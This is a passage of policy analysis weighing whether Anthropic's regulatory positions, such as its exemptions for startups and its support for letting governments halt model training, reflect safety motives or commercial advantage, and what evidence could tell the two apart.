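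A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check its claim that strong safeguards are affordable, or the private test results behind its warnings. Legislators should discount such claims to the extent that Anthropic gains from them, and look for confirmation from people who don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) provided such confirmation when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar warning in 2023, when he told Vox that the incentives of corporations are "horrendously warped, including ours".

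The public record gives the least support to the theory that Anthropic wants to crush startups, because the company asked for exemptions that protect nearly all of them. There is more support for the suspicion that it resists rules that could hurt it. That suspicion explains the 2024 amendments and the October draft, but it is hard to reconcile with the June framework and with Amodei's second essay on pacing, of 30 November, which proposes letting the government stop a company from training a model.

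More evidence of the same kind won't settle the matter, because a company in Anthropic's position would often favor the same policy whether it was pursuing safety or commercial advantage. Internal documents might settle it. So might Anthropic's response to a strict law that was likely to pass and would cost it more than its rivals, but so far it has never had to decide whether to support one.
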